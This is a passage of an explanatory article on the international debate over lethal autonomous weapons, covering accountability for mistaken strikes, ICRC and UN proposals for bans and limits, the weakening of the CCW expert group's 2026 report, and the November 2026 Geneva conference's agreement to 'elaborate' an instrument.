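His argument only partly fits the weapons of 2026, because he had in mind machines much more independent than a munition with an image classifier. The commander in the valley chose the area, the time and the type of target, and can answer for those choices. If the commander had sent the munition over a busy motorway, few people would doubt who was to blame.

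Governments that oppose a new treaty similarly reply that existing law already places duties on people and states. Other governments want new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the CCW's expert group, told Reuters, as ThePrint reported in March 2026. The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This principle is sound, but it doesn't identify which person is responsible in the bus case. Command responsibility doesn't apply because no subordinate committed a crime, and the state isn't responsible if nobody broke a rule.

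Human mistakes leave a similar gap in responsibility. In October 2015 an American gunship crew attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a Taliban-held building, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 personnel but brought no criminal charges because it judged the attack unintentional. Criminal law punishes people for what they chose to do, so it doesn't hold someone responsible for every wrongful death.

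Autonomy could still widen the gap. Investigators could ask the gunship's crew what they had seen and why they fired. The strike on the bus may have resulted from choices by people who labelled images, set a confidence threshold, planned the tests and approved an update. Each might have acted reasonably, and the weapon's records may have burned with the bus. The December draft would require states to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law, which would help establish who did what. It contains no compensation scheme for families who can't prove fault, although such a scheme could help them even if no court convicted anyone.

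### What new rules would prohibit

On 25 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), renewed a joint appeal for binding rules. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people autonomously. They want to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that are "unpredictable". The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of 'moral red line' on killer robots* describes unpredictable weapons as those whose effects the operator can't predict after releasing them. The ICRC wants restrictions on all other autonomous weapons.

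The ban on unpredictable weapons would need a threshold. A munition that errs in 1% of attacks has a predictable error rate, but nobody can predict which attacks will go wrong. The December draft is more precise and forbids using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) connects this rule to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, so the rule would clarify the law more than extend it.

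The ban on targeting people would go further than existing law, which allows attacks on enemy soldiers. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons.

The ICRC would allow attacks on objects only if they are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus, which can become a lawful target if an army uses it to carry troops but may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The rule would exclude buses as targets, but software could still mistake one for a tank.

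The table matches the main proposals to the causes of unintended deaths. The first proposal comes from both the appeal and the December draft, the second from the appeal, the third from the ICRC, and the rest from the draft.

| Proposed rule | Cause it addresses | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| No use if effects can't be anticipated and limited | Software in unfamiliar conditions, opposing weapons that set each other off | Rare faults in a weapon that tested well |
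| No targeting of people | Civilians labelled as fighters, attacks on the wounded or surrendering | People in or near vehicles |
| Only objects that are military by nature | Vans, buses and fuel stations on target lists | A bus labelled as a tank |
| Limits on area, duration and number of attacks | A faulty weapon that keeps attacking | The first wrong attack |
| A way to deactivate or self-destruct | Weapons that remain active after their mission | Failures too fast to stop |
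| No significant change to the mission without a person | Software that departs from its orders | Mistakes made while following orders |
| Realistic testing, and review of major changes | Shared faults, bad training data, faulty updates | Conditions and enemy tricks that testers didn't foresee |
| Training and measures against automation bias | Supervisors who accept a wrong label | Weapons with no supervisor |

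Better testing would probably have done the most to protect the passengers in the valley, because testers could have put buses in front of the camera. Limiting targets to military objects would be more relevant to an attack like the one on the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, since a gas station is not military by nature.

### How the draft became weaker

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026, after three years of work. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the group's description of lethal autonomous weapons, which covers combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch draws almost the same line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons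 as the Pentagon does, so the description covers the tank-hunting munition.

The description may also cover more than states intended. Aurel Sari, who wrote the EJIL: Talk! analysis, points out that a sensor or data-processing program could count as part of a weapon merely because it can contribute to an attack. States might then have to review it under Article 36. That would be a heavy burden, but it could bring some decision-support software under legal review.

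States cut more from the safeguards than from the description. The United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other cuts, including all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those references dealt most directly with software that errs without warning. France said the report also lacked the December draft's limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

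Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Delegates later described the agreed wording as "control and human judgment", which could let a government argue that software may exercise the control.

The report creates no new obligations. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that even sentences containing "must" reflect only duties a state already has. It added that the text doesn't require constant human control over a weapon.

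### The November conference

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the 128. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swissinfo report that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour by November. According to the ICRC, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution in October that called for negotiating an instrument.

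The CCW decides by consensus, so a single party can block an agreement. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that existing law fully applied, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It wanted each state to decide how to keep its weapons under human control. The United States also considered existing law a sufficient framework, so it preferred guidelines to a treaty, as Le Poidevin reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). India supported the US position and warned against rules that would hold back legitimate research.

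The opponents are right that the law already forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon. But it leaves each state to decide which tests are feasible and how much uncertainty a commander may accept. Two armies could use the same munition in the same place under very different limits, and both could say they were obeying the law. Agreed limits on targets, areas and testing would reduce that freedom, which is their main value for civilians and probably one reason some governments resist them.

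Accounts differ on where some other governments stood. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, says that European and NATO states, China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one. It also lists Britain, France and Germany among countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate but would work for one that everyone could support.

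*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal became weaker. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed only to "negotiate" an instrument containing "prohibitions and restrictions", and left open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

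Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the proposal. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for a compromise.

The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reported. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed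 to negotiate one.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one among themselves outside the CCW, as states did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. No single government could then veto the text, and the rules could be much stronger. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined the cluster munitions ban.
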